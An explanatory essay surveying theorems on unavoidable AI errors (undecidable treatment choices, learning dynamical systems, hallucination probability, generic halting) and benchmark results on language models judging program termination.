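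No program can always choose correctly. For any AI that always answers, we can write two rate programs that run the AI on the question in which they appear, as with the contrarian program for halting. Given n, each program runs the AI for n steps. If the AI has not answered by then, both programs output 1/2. If it has answered "treatment 2" after t steps, the program for a₂ outputs 1/2 − 4⁻ᵗ and the program for a₁ outputs 1/2. If it has given any other answer, such as "treatment 1" or an even split, the two outputs are swapped.

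The earlier outputs of 1/2 are still accurate enough, because 4⁻ᵗ is smaller than any error the definition allows before step t. The two programs therefore describe definite rates, and the AI has given a wrong answer about them.

Bastounis and colleagues stress that this task is strictly easier than the halting problem and that their proof does not start from the halting problem. Their result is still close to a classical one. For any program p that takes no input, we can define both rates to be 1/2, except that a₁ is slightly lower if p outputs 0 and a₂ is slightly lower if p outputs 1. An AI that always chose the right treatment would separate the programs that output 0 from those that output 1, and these classes are computably inseparable.

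### The five parts of the paradox

The full theorem has five parts. In terms of the treatment example, they are as follows.

(I) For any choice of exactly one wording per problem in the collection, some program answers all the chosen wordings correctly. On any other wording it may run for ever, but it never gives a wrong answer.

(II) Every program that answers all the wordings is wrong about infinitely many of them.

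(III) No checker that always finishes can correctly tell whether such an AI's answer is right for every question, even if the checker is also given a correct answer. A checker that makes random choices cannot have a better than even chance of judging correctly on every question.

(IV) There is a wording that a program answers correctly, although the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove that the answer is correct.

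(V) Some program takes any wording and a time limit, and outputs either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". Given enough time, it answers every question in which the rates differ.

Part I holds because the collection contains exactly one problem with a tie. If each problem has a single wording, only one question is tied, and a program can store the answer to it. For every other question, the program compares better and better approximations of the rates until one is clearly higher. In part II, the same tied problem comes in infinitely many wordings, and no program can store them all or always recognise them.

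Knowing one correct answer to a question may not be enough to check another, because a question can have several correct answers. This explains what seems odd about Part III. Someone who knows that 7 is a correct reply to "Name a prime number" still has to work out whether 221 is prime. Similarly, someone who knows that treatment 1 is a correct choice can't tell from that whether treatment 2 is equally fast.

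Bastounis and colleagues conclude from the result about random choices that an artificial general intelligence "cannot be 'almost sure'". This goes further than their theorem. They prove that if a checker has a better than even chance of being right on every question in some set, then a program without random choices can check all of those questions correctly. The program gives whichever verdict is more probable, as in the argument about random sampling and halting. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that is right about 95% of the questions people ask, and 95% confidence in its answers would then be reasonable.

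The proof of part IV uses a tied question whose two rate programs never output clearly different numbers, although the axioms cannot prove this. The AI recommends an even split, which is correct only if the rates are equal. The axioms therefore cannot prove that the answer is correct, because such a proof would also prove the tie. The question resembles the Turing machines that run for ever although set theory cannot prove that they do. The proof assumes that the axioms do not prove certain false statements.

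### What does the "I don't know" function achieve?

The program in part V computes the two rates more and more accurately until the approximations differ by more than twice the permitted error, and then outputs the treatment with the higher rate. If time runs out first, it outputs "I don't know".

Bastounis and colleagues define an "I don't know" function for such a system. The function is 1 for each question the system answers given enough time, and 0 for each question on which it always outputs "I don't know". In the treatment example, it is 0 for ties and 1 for everything else. No program that always finishes can compute this function, because that program would recognise every tie. But a program can eventually confirm each 1 by finding approximations that are far enough apart.

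Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a sound system with an adjustable time limit can cover a given set of questions if and only if some program can eventually confirm that a question belongs to the set and some program answers every question in the set correctly. The function therefore describes coverage under time limits and shows which kinds are possible, but it does not provide a method for making a chatbot abstain at the right times, which they call "a serious challenge". They suggest that a chatbot could hand questions of a recognised type to a specialised program such as the one in part V.

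The program in part V never answers a tied question, even though every sensible answer to that question is correct. A patient or doctor would get more from a program that could also answer "The treatments are practically equally fast." Such a program can always give a true answer in finite time, because it only has to establish either that one treatment is faster or that the rates differ by less than one part in a billion.

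### How much does the wrong choice cost?

In the theorem, an answer is correct if its durations are within 0.1 of a best pair. If treatment 1 for 2 seconds is best, treatment 2 for 2 seconds is clearly wrong by this standard, but the patient may not notice the difference. In the version of the proof written for the programming language MATLAB, t is the AI's running time in seconds. If the AI takes 10 seconds, one rate is lower than the other by about one millionth. For a dose of 1, the wrong treatment then takes 2.000004 seconds instead of 2.

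An AI that answered faster could make a worse choice. If it answered after one second, it would face rates of 1/2 and 1/4, and the treatment it chose would take twice as long as necessary. But a program can avoid such bad choices by computing both rates to within 2⁻³⁰ and then choosing the treatment whose rate looks higher. If the rates are about 1/2, that treatment takes less than ten billionths of a second longer than the fastest one. The theorem rules out a program that always finds the fastest treatment, but not one that always finds a treatment almost as fast.

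### How long is a failing question?

Bastounis and colleagues give an explicit bound. For any AI that always answers and any number N, one can write down N questions that it gets wrong, each of length at most

length of the AI's program + 3,300 + log₁₀ N

characters if the rate programs are in MATLAB. The AI's program appears in the bound because the question has to contain it, as in the halting case. The 3,300 characters cover the wording of the question and the code that reverses the AI's choice.

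The errors are less varied than the last term suggests. A trillion failing questions need only 12 more characters than one, because the questions differ only in the number of treatments. Each extra treatment has a rate of 0, so it serves no purpose, like the idle lines in the contrarian programs.

Bastounis and colleagues reply to the worry about the question's length, in part, by arguing that it only needs to contain the part of the AI that does basic arithmetic, which they expect to be a tiny part of the whole. That may be true of some future system, but a language model has no separate arithmetic program to copy out, because the same parameters produce its answers on all subjects. A question for a model with a trillion parameters would still take up about two terabytes.

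Their other reply is that a system with human-level intelligence must accept questions of any length. A person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of 00...01 however many zeros it has, so a machine that refused long questions would fail some version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. But finding that digit only requires skipping to the end of the string, whereas answering the failing question about treatments requires working out what a two-terabyte program does. A person would probably need to run the program on a computer to do that.

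Bastounis and colleagues also tried similar questions on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude. The chatbots solved one example about treatments and got another wrong. These errors were ordinary mistakes on questions that other programs can answer. They do not illustrate the theorem, because the questions an AI fails in the theorem contain that AI's own program, and the developers of these chatbots had not published theirs.

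### Is a program another way of saying a number?

The case for applying the theorem to intelligent machines in general depends on the claim that they must answer consistently when a question is rephrased. People who learn that Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm tall can say who is taller, whichever of them the question mentions first. Bastounis and colleagues call this ability the core of scientific discussion, communication and reasoning, and say that one could hardly set an exam without it. They argue that a machine must have it to pass the Turing test, because the judge could tell both participants to reason consistently.

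This is convincing for ordinary rewordings. It is less clear that replacing a number with a program is a rewording in this sense. Suppose that both rates are 1/2 if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If it is false, a₁ is slightly lower when the smallest counterexample is a multiple of 4, and a₂ is slightly lower otherwise. A short program can approximate each rate by checking more and more even numbers. If the conjecture is true, the formal definition makes the question about these rates equivalent to the question in which both rates are 1/2. But someone could fully understand both questions without knowing that they are equivalent, whereas anyone who understands the two questions about Lisa and John can see that they are.

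People do not reason consistently in this wider sense, so a machine could match them without doing so. If the judge told a person to be consistent, that person could only try, and would sometimes have to admit not knowing the answer. Bastounis and colleagues agree that people sometimes admit this, and they recommend that machines do the same. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to demand an answer to every question, but it does not show that ordinary rewording leads to errors.

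They add that answering a question can be easier than recognising an equivalent wording. If the number of polar bears in the Sahara is written as zero times a₁, the answer is 0 whatever program describes a₁. The treatment question is partly like this, because one can tell which treatment to choose without knowing either rate exactly.

### Do scientists ask such questions?

Bastounis and colleagues write that collections of this kind are "everywhere in the sciences". The treatment problem is a small linear programme, a problem of minimising a sum of quantities under constraints that are also sums. Companies and public bodies use linear programmes to plan flights, budgets and production. The theorem also covers LASSO, a statistical method for explaining data with only a few of the available variables.

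These methods are common, but their inputs are usually fractions, decimals or measurements. Exact arithmetic solves a linear programme with fractions as inputs, however close the tie. A measurement such as 0.50 ± 0.01 may leave the better treatment unknown because information is missing, and a person would have the same problem. Scientists sometimes have numbers in the form of programs, such as a simulation that can calculate a rate to any accuracy. They could then meet a near tie, but they would have no reason to write a simulation that runs an AI and reverses its choice.

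Near ties matter more when people care about the solution itself and not just its objective value. A researcher may use LASSO to find out which of two genes is associated with a disease. If both explain the data almost equally well, a tiny change in the numbers can switch the result from one gene to the other. This difficulty doesn't depend on undecidability, and it would be sensible for a program to report that the data barely distinguish the two genes.

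### Learning a system from measurements

In *Adversarial Dynamical Systems Reveal Limits and Rules for Trustworthy Data-Driven Learning*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko study when an algorithm can learn how a system behaves from scientists' observations alone. *Nature Communications* published the paper in 2026 as *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*.

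A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum or the Arctic sea ice. The algorithm is given pairs of states, the second one step after the first, but not the rule. It uses these pairs to try to learn the spectrum of the system's Koopman operator, which turns any measurement of the system into the same measurement one step later. The spectrum describes patterns that each step multiplies by a fixed number, at least approximately. In monthly data, a constant pattern has the number 1, and a pattern that shrinks by 1% a month has 0.99. A yearly cycle has a complex number whose twelfth power is 1.

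Colbrook and colleagues prove that for some broad classes of systems, no algorithm's estimates approach the correct spectrum for every system in the class, even with unlimited and arbitrarily accurate data. One such class is certain smooth, reversible rules on an interval, and another is continuous, reversible, area-preserving rules on a disk. The motion of an ideal frictionless system similarly preserves volume in its space of states.

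The proof for the disk builds an adversarial system against a given algorithm. At any stage, the algorithm has seen only finitely many data points, so one can deform the system between them, which changes the spectrum drastically but leaves the data the same. One then supplies more data until the algorithm's estimate approaches the new spectrum. The process repeats, with each deformation inside a smaller disk. The deformed systems converge to a final system, on which the algorithm's estimates switch back and forth forever.

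This resembles the proof about learning an order from examples, where every guess about the order's shape leads to a change in the order. It is also an instance of claim (a), because the system that defeats an algorithm depends on that algorithm. For any one system, an algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs that system's spectrum succeeds. Colbrook and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms can sometimes work for a single known system, but want guarantees for whole classes of systems.

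The obstacle also differs from undecidability, because any finite amount of data fits systems with very different spectra, whereas in the treatment question the two programs determine the answer completely. The theorem applies even to hypothetical computers that calculate with exact real numbers.

The result also applies to algorithms that make random choices, since none can guarantee success with a probability above 50% for every system in the class. The University of Cambridge's announcement called this a best possible result of "50/50". An algorithm could succeed on nearly every system that scientists study and still have at most a 50% chance of success on a system constructed to make it fail. The figure therefore does not mean that algorithms fail on half of all systems or that half of their predictions are wrong.

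### When is learning possible?

The same work also contains algorithms that succeed under suitable assumptions. Colbrook and colleagues identify two obstacles. First, an algorithm may be unable to determine when it has enough data, because averages over time can converge arbitrarily slowly. Second, it may be unable to distinguish temporary behaviour from behaviour that lasts. Knowing how smooth the system's rule is helps with the first obstacle, and knowing that the system preserves volume helps with the second.

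One measure of a problem's difficulty is how many limits an algorithm must take one after another. With two limits, for example, the algorithm collects more and more data for a fixed set of measured quantities, and only then enlarges the set. No general rule specifies how much data is enough at each stage.

| What one knows about a continuous system | Successive limits needed |
|---|---|
| It preserves volume, and its rule has a known degree of smoothness | 1 |
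| Its rule has a known degree of smoothness | 2 |
| It preserves volume | 2 |
| Nothing more | 3 |

In the most favourable case, the algorithm also gives error bounds, so users can tell how far to trust its output. Some questions remain harder even then. For smooth, volume-preserving systems on a torus (a ring-shaped surface), an algorithm needs two limits, rather than one, to determine whether the system has any exact pattern of this kind that repeats or changes in some other way.

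The successful methods work on systems that scientists encounter in practice. Colbrook and colleagues tested the methods on a standard oscillator, a chaotic fluid flow, heart recordings and sea surface heights. On the oscillator, a widely used older method produced false patterns, and adding more measured quantities did not remove them.

They also analysed monthly satellite data on Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. Using the error bounds, they identified 17 reliable patterns among many false ones, including a slow decline concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas. Their method forecast which areas would have ice more accurately than the deep-learning system IceNet and a leading physical model at all lead times from two to six months. The method took less than a second to train on a laptop, whereas IceNet took more than a day on a graphics processor.

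Colbrook and colleagues call the failures "neither rare nor pathological". The classes in their theorems include systems that physicists and mathematicians study, and slow convergence is a familiar problem in real data. But the particular systems in the proofs are built to make a given algorithm fail, and the theorems do not measure how often similar systems occur in nature. Scientists can use the impossibility result to identify which assumptions to check before trusting an algorithm.

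They also suggest that their work may help explain hallucinations, because a language model produces a sentence one step at a time and a small change in the prompt can lead to a very different text. This is an analogy that the theorems do not cover. Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead even when one knows their rules exactly, whereas the theorems are about learning a spectrum when the rule is unknown. Neither describes a chatbot that invents a court case in its first sentence, since the error did not build up over a long text and the chatbot was not estimating a spectrum.

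## How often would the unavoidable errors occur?

Infinitely many errors can still be rare, as with the model that errs only on questions whose number is a perfect square. Suzuki and colleagues illustrate this with weights of the form (1/2)ⁱ. If users ask question i with probability (1/2)ⁱ, they ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. They ask a question numbered 21 or higher with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million questions. A model that errs on all of those questions and no others therefore makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a million questions. With the same probabilities, a model that errs only on question 1 is wrong half of the time.

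For any other distribution, the probabilities of all questions also add up to 1, so some finite set of questions accounts for at least 99.9999% of the total. A program can store the answers to that set in a table. This works for halting questions, and even for the questions in Suzuki and colleagues' Theorem 8, where every computable model gets infinitely many answers wrong. If the correct answers are not computable and every question has some chance of coming up, no model has an error rate of exactly zero. But for any error rate above zero, some model has a lower one.

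### Learning the answers by heart

The table exists, but a developer would have to find out what belongs in it. Suzuki and colleagues investigate whether training can achieve this. They define the hallucination probability of a model h as

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S)),

where S is a question drawn at random from some distribution and F₀(S) is the set of acceptable answers to it.

Their main result, Theorem 21, assumes that the training data are clean and sufficient. Clean means that the example questions come independently from the same distribution as the users' questions, and every example answer is acceptable. Under these assumptions, one training method works for every truth and every distribution. With enough examples, it can meet any error rate and level of confidence we ask for, such as an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. The truth need not be computable, but every question must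 have at least one acceptable answer. For a question that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle, such as whether the continuum hypothesis is true, they would accept the reply that it can be neither proved nor disproved.

The method in the proof, Rote Memorizer, stores every example question with its answer. If a user asks a stored question, it outputs the stored answer. Otherwise, it outputs an empty string.

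This works because we can choose a length that questions rarely exceed, and only finitely many questions are that short. Some of these are so improbable that even their combined probability is negligible. Each of the others has probability at least p, for some p > 0, so the chance that it is missing from m examples is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which approaches 0 as m grows. With enough examples, the memoriser's data almost certainly includes all of these more probable questions.

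The proof also gives a sufficient number of examples. Suppose that questions use 27 symbols (the letters and a space), that just under 0.5% of them are longer than n characters, and that we want an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. With A = 27ⁿ⁺¹, the number is about

(A / 0.005) × ln(A / 0.01).

| Length limit n | A question that fits | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | is ice wet | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
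| 20 | is a shark a fish | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 29 | what is the capital of france | 2 × 10⁴⁷ |

For 20 characters, A alone is more than 10³⁰. A machine that had read a trillion examples every second since the Big Bang would have read fewer than that.

A cleverer method could not avoid such numbers without further assumptions. Suppose that users draw from 2m questions with equal probability and the training data contain m examples, so the model has seen at most half of the questions. If the answers follow no pattern, like the pets' birthdays in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the examples don't help with the rest. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for every training method there is some set of correct answers for which the average error rate is at least 25% if there are two possible answers, and at least 50% if there are infinitely many. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of up to 20 characters,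 so even 10²⁸ examples would not be enough in the worst case. If nothing is known about the questions' length, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution of questions.

The positive theorem is therefore as remote from practice as the negative one, because Theorem 21 needs more data than anybody could collect, while the diagonal proof constructs errors on questions that nobody has a reason to ask. A memoriser also cannot answer 1,234 + 4,321 until it has seen that sum, whereas a program that has the school method can add any two numbers. Suzuki and colleagues claim only that diagonal arguments cannot explain the errors people meet in practice, and that the causes must lie in the data or in the algorithm, including how much computing time it needs. This seems right for any fixed distribution, since undecidability alone sets no minimum error rate that applies to all models.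 But a model of practical size might still be unable to reach a low rate.

Suzuki and colleagues defend ignoring improbable errors by comparing them to failures in data compression. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, recording 1,000 tosses directly takes 1,000 bits. A scheme that has codes only for sequences with at most 130 tails needs 553 bits. Almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences have no code, but together they occur less than 1% of the time. Engineers accept such failures, though Suzuki and colleagues grant that what counts as negligible can depend on the application.

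### Machines that fall off the tape

Theorem 21 doesn't establish what share of a natural class of queries is hard. For the halting problem, one can ask how well a program does on all machines of a given size as that size grows. This differs from the hallucination probability for a fixed distribution because the questions keep getting longer, so no finite table can cover them all.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, considered Turing machines whose tape has a left end but is infinite to the right. Each machine starts at the left end, and if it tries to move further left, it falls off and the computation ends. They proved that a fast program can correctly decide halting for a share of the n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows. The program simulates a machine for n steps and checks whether it halts or falls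 off before repeating a state.

An n-state machine has 2n instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. If we choose the instructions at random and n is large, the machine will probably enter a new state at each of its first few thousand steps. The instruction it follows in a new state is independent of the earlier ones, so it is equally likely to move left or right at each of these steps, like a random walk. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind falls off the end of the tape with probability 1.

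For very large n, about half of the machines fall off the tape at the first step, 5/8 by the third and 11/16 by the fifth. The rest fall off more slowly, with the total reaching 99% after about 6,400 steps. Almost none halt first. The result is correct, but the machines it covers do almost nothing, and a machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is not typical of them.

The proof fails if the tape has no left end, as in the busy beaver problem. For such tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that at least 13.5% of machines are easy to decide, because that many have no instruction that leads to the halting state and so never halt. They found it unsatisfactory that the result depends on the type of tape. They also warned that almost all C++ programs are trivial if every text with a syntax error counts as a C++ program that does nothing.

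Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes such results as cases of "an anomaly stealing the result". The clearest example is an invented language called SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program consists of spaces, the computer runs the program as ordinary C++. Otherwise, the program halts at once. Any C++ program can be rewritten in SpaciousC++, but almost every SpaciousC++ program halts immediately. A tester that recognises these programs and abstains on the rest has a failure rate that approaches zero, without analysing any C++ code.

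### How fast can the exceptions disappear?

Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that, even on a one-way tape, no program can decide halting on a set of machines if the fraction left out shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. According to Valmari, this is true for every kind of tape. The proof uses the fact that adding unused states to a machine doesn't change what it does.

No sound program can abstain on only an exponentially small share of machines, such as one in 2ⁿ of those with n states. If one did, we could use it to find out whether any machine halts. For a five-state machine, we would give the program larger and larger copies, padded with unused states in every possible way. A copy has to keep the original's ten instructions, and with n states there are 4(n + 1) possibilities for each instruction, so copies make up about one in 10³⁶ of all 1,000-state machines. One in 2¹⁰⁰⁰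 is a far smaller share, about one in 10³⁰¹. At some size there would therefore be more copies than machines on which the program abstains, so it would have to answer for at least one copy, and that answer would also be right for the original. The same method would work for a machine with any number of states, so we could decide halting for every machine, which is impossible.

A small change in how we write machines down removes the positive result. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, considers only machines in which high-numbered states do not appear near the beginning of the program. These machines can compute everything that other Turing machines can, but no single program can decide halting for almost all of them, whether the tape is infinite in one direction or both.

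Some other undecidable problems are also hard on more than a few exceptional inputs. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, prove that for some finite sets of string-rewriting rules, no program can decide for almost all pairs of strings whether the rules make them equal.

### Languages that do not waste space

One way to rule out languages like SpaciousC++ is to require that programs not be much longer than necessary. Call a programming language optimal if, for every program in any other language, it has a program that prints the same string and is at most a fixed number of bits longer. This number can depend on the other language but not on the program. SpaciousC++ is not optimal, because it doubles the length of every useful program.

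In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen study programs without input in such languages, counting both wrong and missing answers as failures. In any optimal language, a given solver's failure rate on programs of up to n bits stays above some positive number once n is large enough.

The proof uses the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knows this number can work out which of those programs halt, and describing the number takes about n bits. If a solver failed on only one program in 2ᵈ, we could count its "yes" answers and get the number to within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ. Correcting this count would take only about n − d bits. If d were large, the solver, the correction and d itself would together describe the number in fewer bits than it needs. So d has a limit that depends on the solver.

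This limit can be extremely large, because the description must include the solver. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Unless a much smaller program gives the same answers, the proof shows only that the model fails on about one program in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that, at infinitely many program lengths, every solver fails on at least some positive share of programs, and that this minimum share is the same for all solvers. In the proof, however, the length n is a number whose binary digits begin with a program for the solver. For the same model, n would be around 2 to the power of 16 trillion, so the programs would be far too long to write down. The theorems rule out a solver whose failure rate approaches zero as programs get longer, whether or not the solver makes random choices, but they don't establish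 how often a large model must fail on programs of ordinary length.

However, for any positive share, some solver fails on less than that share of programs at infinitely many lengths. The share of programs that halt never settles as program length grows, but it keeps returning close to a highest level. The solver waits until nearly that share of programs has halted and answers "no" for the rest. At lengths where the share that halts is close to its highest level, only a few of these guesses are wrong. A sound solver must abstain instead of guessing, and in some optimal languages every sound solver leaves at least the same fixed share of programs unanswered at all large lengths.

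The failure rate also depends on the exact question. In some languages, the computer ignores everything after the end of a program, so most long texts are short programs followed by junk. Valmari proves that for programs without input in these languages, a large enough table of answers for short programs can make the failure rate as low as one likes. But if the question is whether a program halts when given its own text as input, the junk is part of the input, and every solver fails on more than a fixed share of programs at infinitely many lengths. Valmari also proves that the failure rate is positive in languages where, for every program, some fixed share of all long programs behaves just like it. Valmari could not determine whether C++ is such a language.

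Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most programs stop quickly or never halt*, assign probabilities to running times as well as programs. From these, an algorithm can calculate a time after which a program that is still running has less than, say, a one in a million chance of ever halting. But they have to assume that the distribution over running times is computable, and the result depends heavily on this assumption because every such distribution makes very long times improbable. The result alone gives no reason to think that a particular program that has run for a year will never stop.

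### When simple questions are more likely

The results about machines and optimal languages give every program of the same size equal weight, but people tend to write orderly programs and ask about orderly things. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, use a distribution that favours simplicity. It gives a string x the probability

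m(x) = 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾,

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, in a language where one can tell where each program ends. (The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to an "undefined" outcome.) A thousand 0s in a row are far more probable than a typical result of a thousand coin tosses, because a short program prints the 0s.

This is called the universal distribution, m. For every distribution P that a program can approximate from below, there is a constant c such that m(x) is at least P(x)/c for every x.

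Li and Vitanyi prove that, for any algorithm that always finishes, the average running time on inputs of length n under the universal distribution is of the same order as the longest running time on any input of that length. For example, the sorting method Quicksort takes about n log n steps on a randomly ordered list of n items, but a simple version takes about n² steps on a list already sorted. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps compared with a trillion. Sorted lists are easy to describe, so the universal distribution makes them likely enough to raise the average to the order of n².

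To prove this in general, we can run the algorithm on all inputs of length n and pick the slowest, taking the first if there is a tie. Let P be a distribution that gives this input the total probability that m gives to all inputs of length n. A program can approximate P from below, so m gives the slowest input at least 1/c of that total. The average time under m for inputs of length n is therefore at least 1/c of the longest time.

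A similar argument applies to errors about halting. A program that contains a model can print the model's contrarian question, padded with idle lines, at every sufficiently large length. So under the universal distribution, the model gets at least a fixed share of the questions of each such length wrong. But Li and Vitanyi point out that this share depends on how easy the worst inputs are to describe. Here the description contains the model, so for a two-terabyte model the guaranteed share is again about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

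Some argue that the universal distribution describes real inputs better than a uniform one does, because real inputs often come from simple processes. That is plausible for sorted lists, but weighting inputs this way does not make contrarian questions common, since a process that produces them has to include a copy of the model.

The proportion of halting questions that are hard depends on how one encodes and samples programs, and none of these distributions is based on records of what people ask.

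### Infinitely many errors in language generation

Another branch of theory, which studies generation in the limit, has recently begun to examine the frequency of errors directly. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced this model in 2024, building on Gold's work on language learning. In the model, a language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output an unrevealed string from that language. The algorithm succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

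Gold's learner has to identify the language, but this algorithm only has to produce new examples of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (July 2026), Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang allowed infinitely many errors but limited how often they occur. They proved that this makes generation possible for more collections, even if the share of steps with an error must approach zero.

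Their example is a tree that splits in two at every node. The top node holds one string, each node on the second level holds two, each on the third holds three, and so on. The strings along each infinite path down the tree make up a language. When the adversary reveals a string, every other string at the same node must also belong to the language, so the algorithm can safely output one of those. It has to guess only when the adversary has just revealed the last string at a node. The adversary needs at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps to use up 100 nodes, so at most about 2% of those steps are errors. For 1,000 nodes, the figure is 0.2%.

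But the adversary can make all of these guesses wrong. If the algorithm guesses a string below one branch, the adversary continues down the other. So no algorithm can guarantee only finitely many errors on this collection.

Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that every error rate above zero, up to and including 100%, is the lowest achievable rate for some collection. The rate is 100% for the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers. The adversary always reveals a number larger than any that it or the algorithm has mentioned, so the algorithm never outputs a correct number.

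These results have little to do with undecidability, because the "algorithm" can be any function, computable or not. The algorithm fails because the examples so far do not determine where the path goes next. The proofs also use uncountable collections of languages. Only countably many languages can be listed by a program, and for those, finitely many errors are enough by the earlier theorem. The formal setup contains no questions, so an "error" is a string outside the language, not a wrong answer to a user's question.

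### Users who look for errors

A low hallucination probability is reassuring if users' questions come from the distribution used to measure it. But some users choose questions they expect the model to get wrong. It then matters whether the model or the questions are chosen first, as it did in the diagonal proofs. For any fixed distribution of questions, some model has an error rate as low as we like. But if the model is chosen first and gets at least one question wrong, an adversary can ask only that question and make the error rate 100%.

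An adversary without special knowledge can find errors by trying many random questions, as long as the errors are not too rare. If a model is wrong about one question in a million, someone who tries a million random questions has a 63% chance of finding an error. They can then publish the question, and thousands of people may repeat it. If they do, a question that was rare in the training data becomes common in use, and Theorem 21's assumption that the training data and the questions people ask come from the same distribution no longer holds.

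Random search would never find an error with a probability of one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. But an adversary who has the model's program can use the contrarian construction to produce a failing question directly, so a low error rate doesn't protect the model. A deployed chatbot is still protected, because the question is about 500,000 times too long for it to read. A sound model that may abstain is also safe, because it would reply "I don't know" to every such question.

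Adversaries who can only ask short questions may still find many failures, but the halting theorem does not imply that any of those failures are unavoidable.

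## How well do models answer undecidable kinds of question in practice?

Researchers have to measure how often a model errs on programs of ordinary length, because the halting theorem does not determine the error rate. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 termination category of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. The set includes artificial test cases and real-world code, and 65.6% of the programs terminate.

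Here "terminates" means that the program stops on every possible input, whereas the halting problem concerns one given input. A program that reads a single 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and it counts as non-terminating if even one of them makes it run for ever.

### Scores and penalties

A model could answer that a program terminates, that it does not, or that the answer is unknown. If it answered that the program does not terminate, it also had to supply a witness, which is a graph of a path that enters an infinite loop and goes around it. UAutomizer, one of the competition's verification tools, then checked the witness. Sultan and colleagues kept the competition's scoring rule, which penalises errors heavily.

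| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | 2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, valid witness | 1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

If a program terminates with probability p, answering "terminates" earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same if the witness is certain to be valid and higher otherwise, so a model that is 90% sure of either answer should abstain.

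Sultan and colleagues advised the models in the prompt to abstain when in doubt, but GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 0.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.3%. They got more abstentions by sampling ten answers to each question and recording "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed.

| Model | Score with one answer | Score when ten answers had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
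| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The highest possible score was 4,079. The best verification tool, PROTON, scored 3,685, and the next best, UAutomizer, scored 3,334, so GPT-5 and Claude would have placed second and third. The comparison is rough because the models and the tools used very different amounts and kinds of computing.

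The weaker models gained most from the second method. Qwen3-32B was evidently often wrong when it contradicted itself, and recording "unknown" in those cases raised its score by thousands of points.

Sultan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1. The score for terminating programs combines the share of a model's "terminates" verdicts that are correct with the share of terminating programs it identifies. The score for non-terminating programs is calculated the same way. With single answers, GPT-5 scored 0.98 for terminating programs and 0.97 for non-terminating ones.

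It did much worse at justifying its verdicts. Only 41.4% of its correct "does not terminate" answers came with a valid witness, although all its witnesses had the right format. (The competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers does, so the official figure might have been higher.) On 40 short programs, Claude produced a valid witness 80% of the time. When it could instead give a formula for the inputs that cause an infinite loop, such as "x < −1 and y > 0", it was right 87% of the time. The format therefore seems to explain only a little of the problem, most of which probably comes from longer or harder programs.

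Accuracy also fell as programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly called terminating averaged 13,492 tokens, compared with 4,422 for those it correctly called terminating. It failed on 15% of the programs in the main group of multithreaded programs, which run several parts at the same time, but hardly ever failed on simple loops, arrays and recursion.

### Smaller tests and newer models

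Meta released the third model in the table, CWM (Code World Model), for research on how models understand code. In *CWM*, the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) had already given it a smaller termination test, with 115 terminating and 115 non-terminating programs translated from C into Python. A model had to answer either that a program always stops or that it runs for ever on a particular input. The second answer counted as correct if the program was one of the non-terminating ones and was still running on that input after five seconds.

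On a test of whether programs terminate, CWM and Qwen3-32B both scored about 94% when they could reason at length first. When CWM had to answer at once, it scored 37%, below the 50% from always answering "terminates". Undecidability gives no reason to expect 230 short programs to be difficult, but the team had expected a difficult test because termination is undecidable, and the high scores surprised them.

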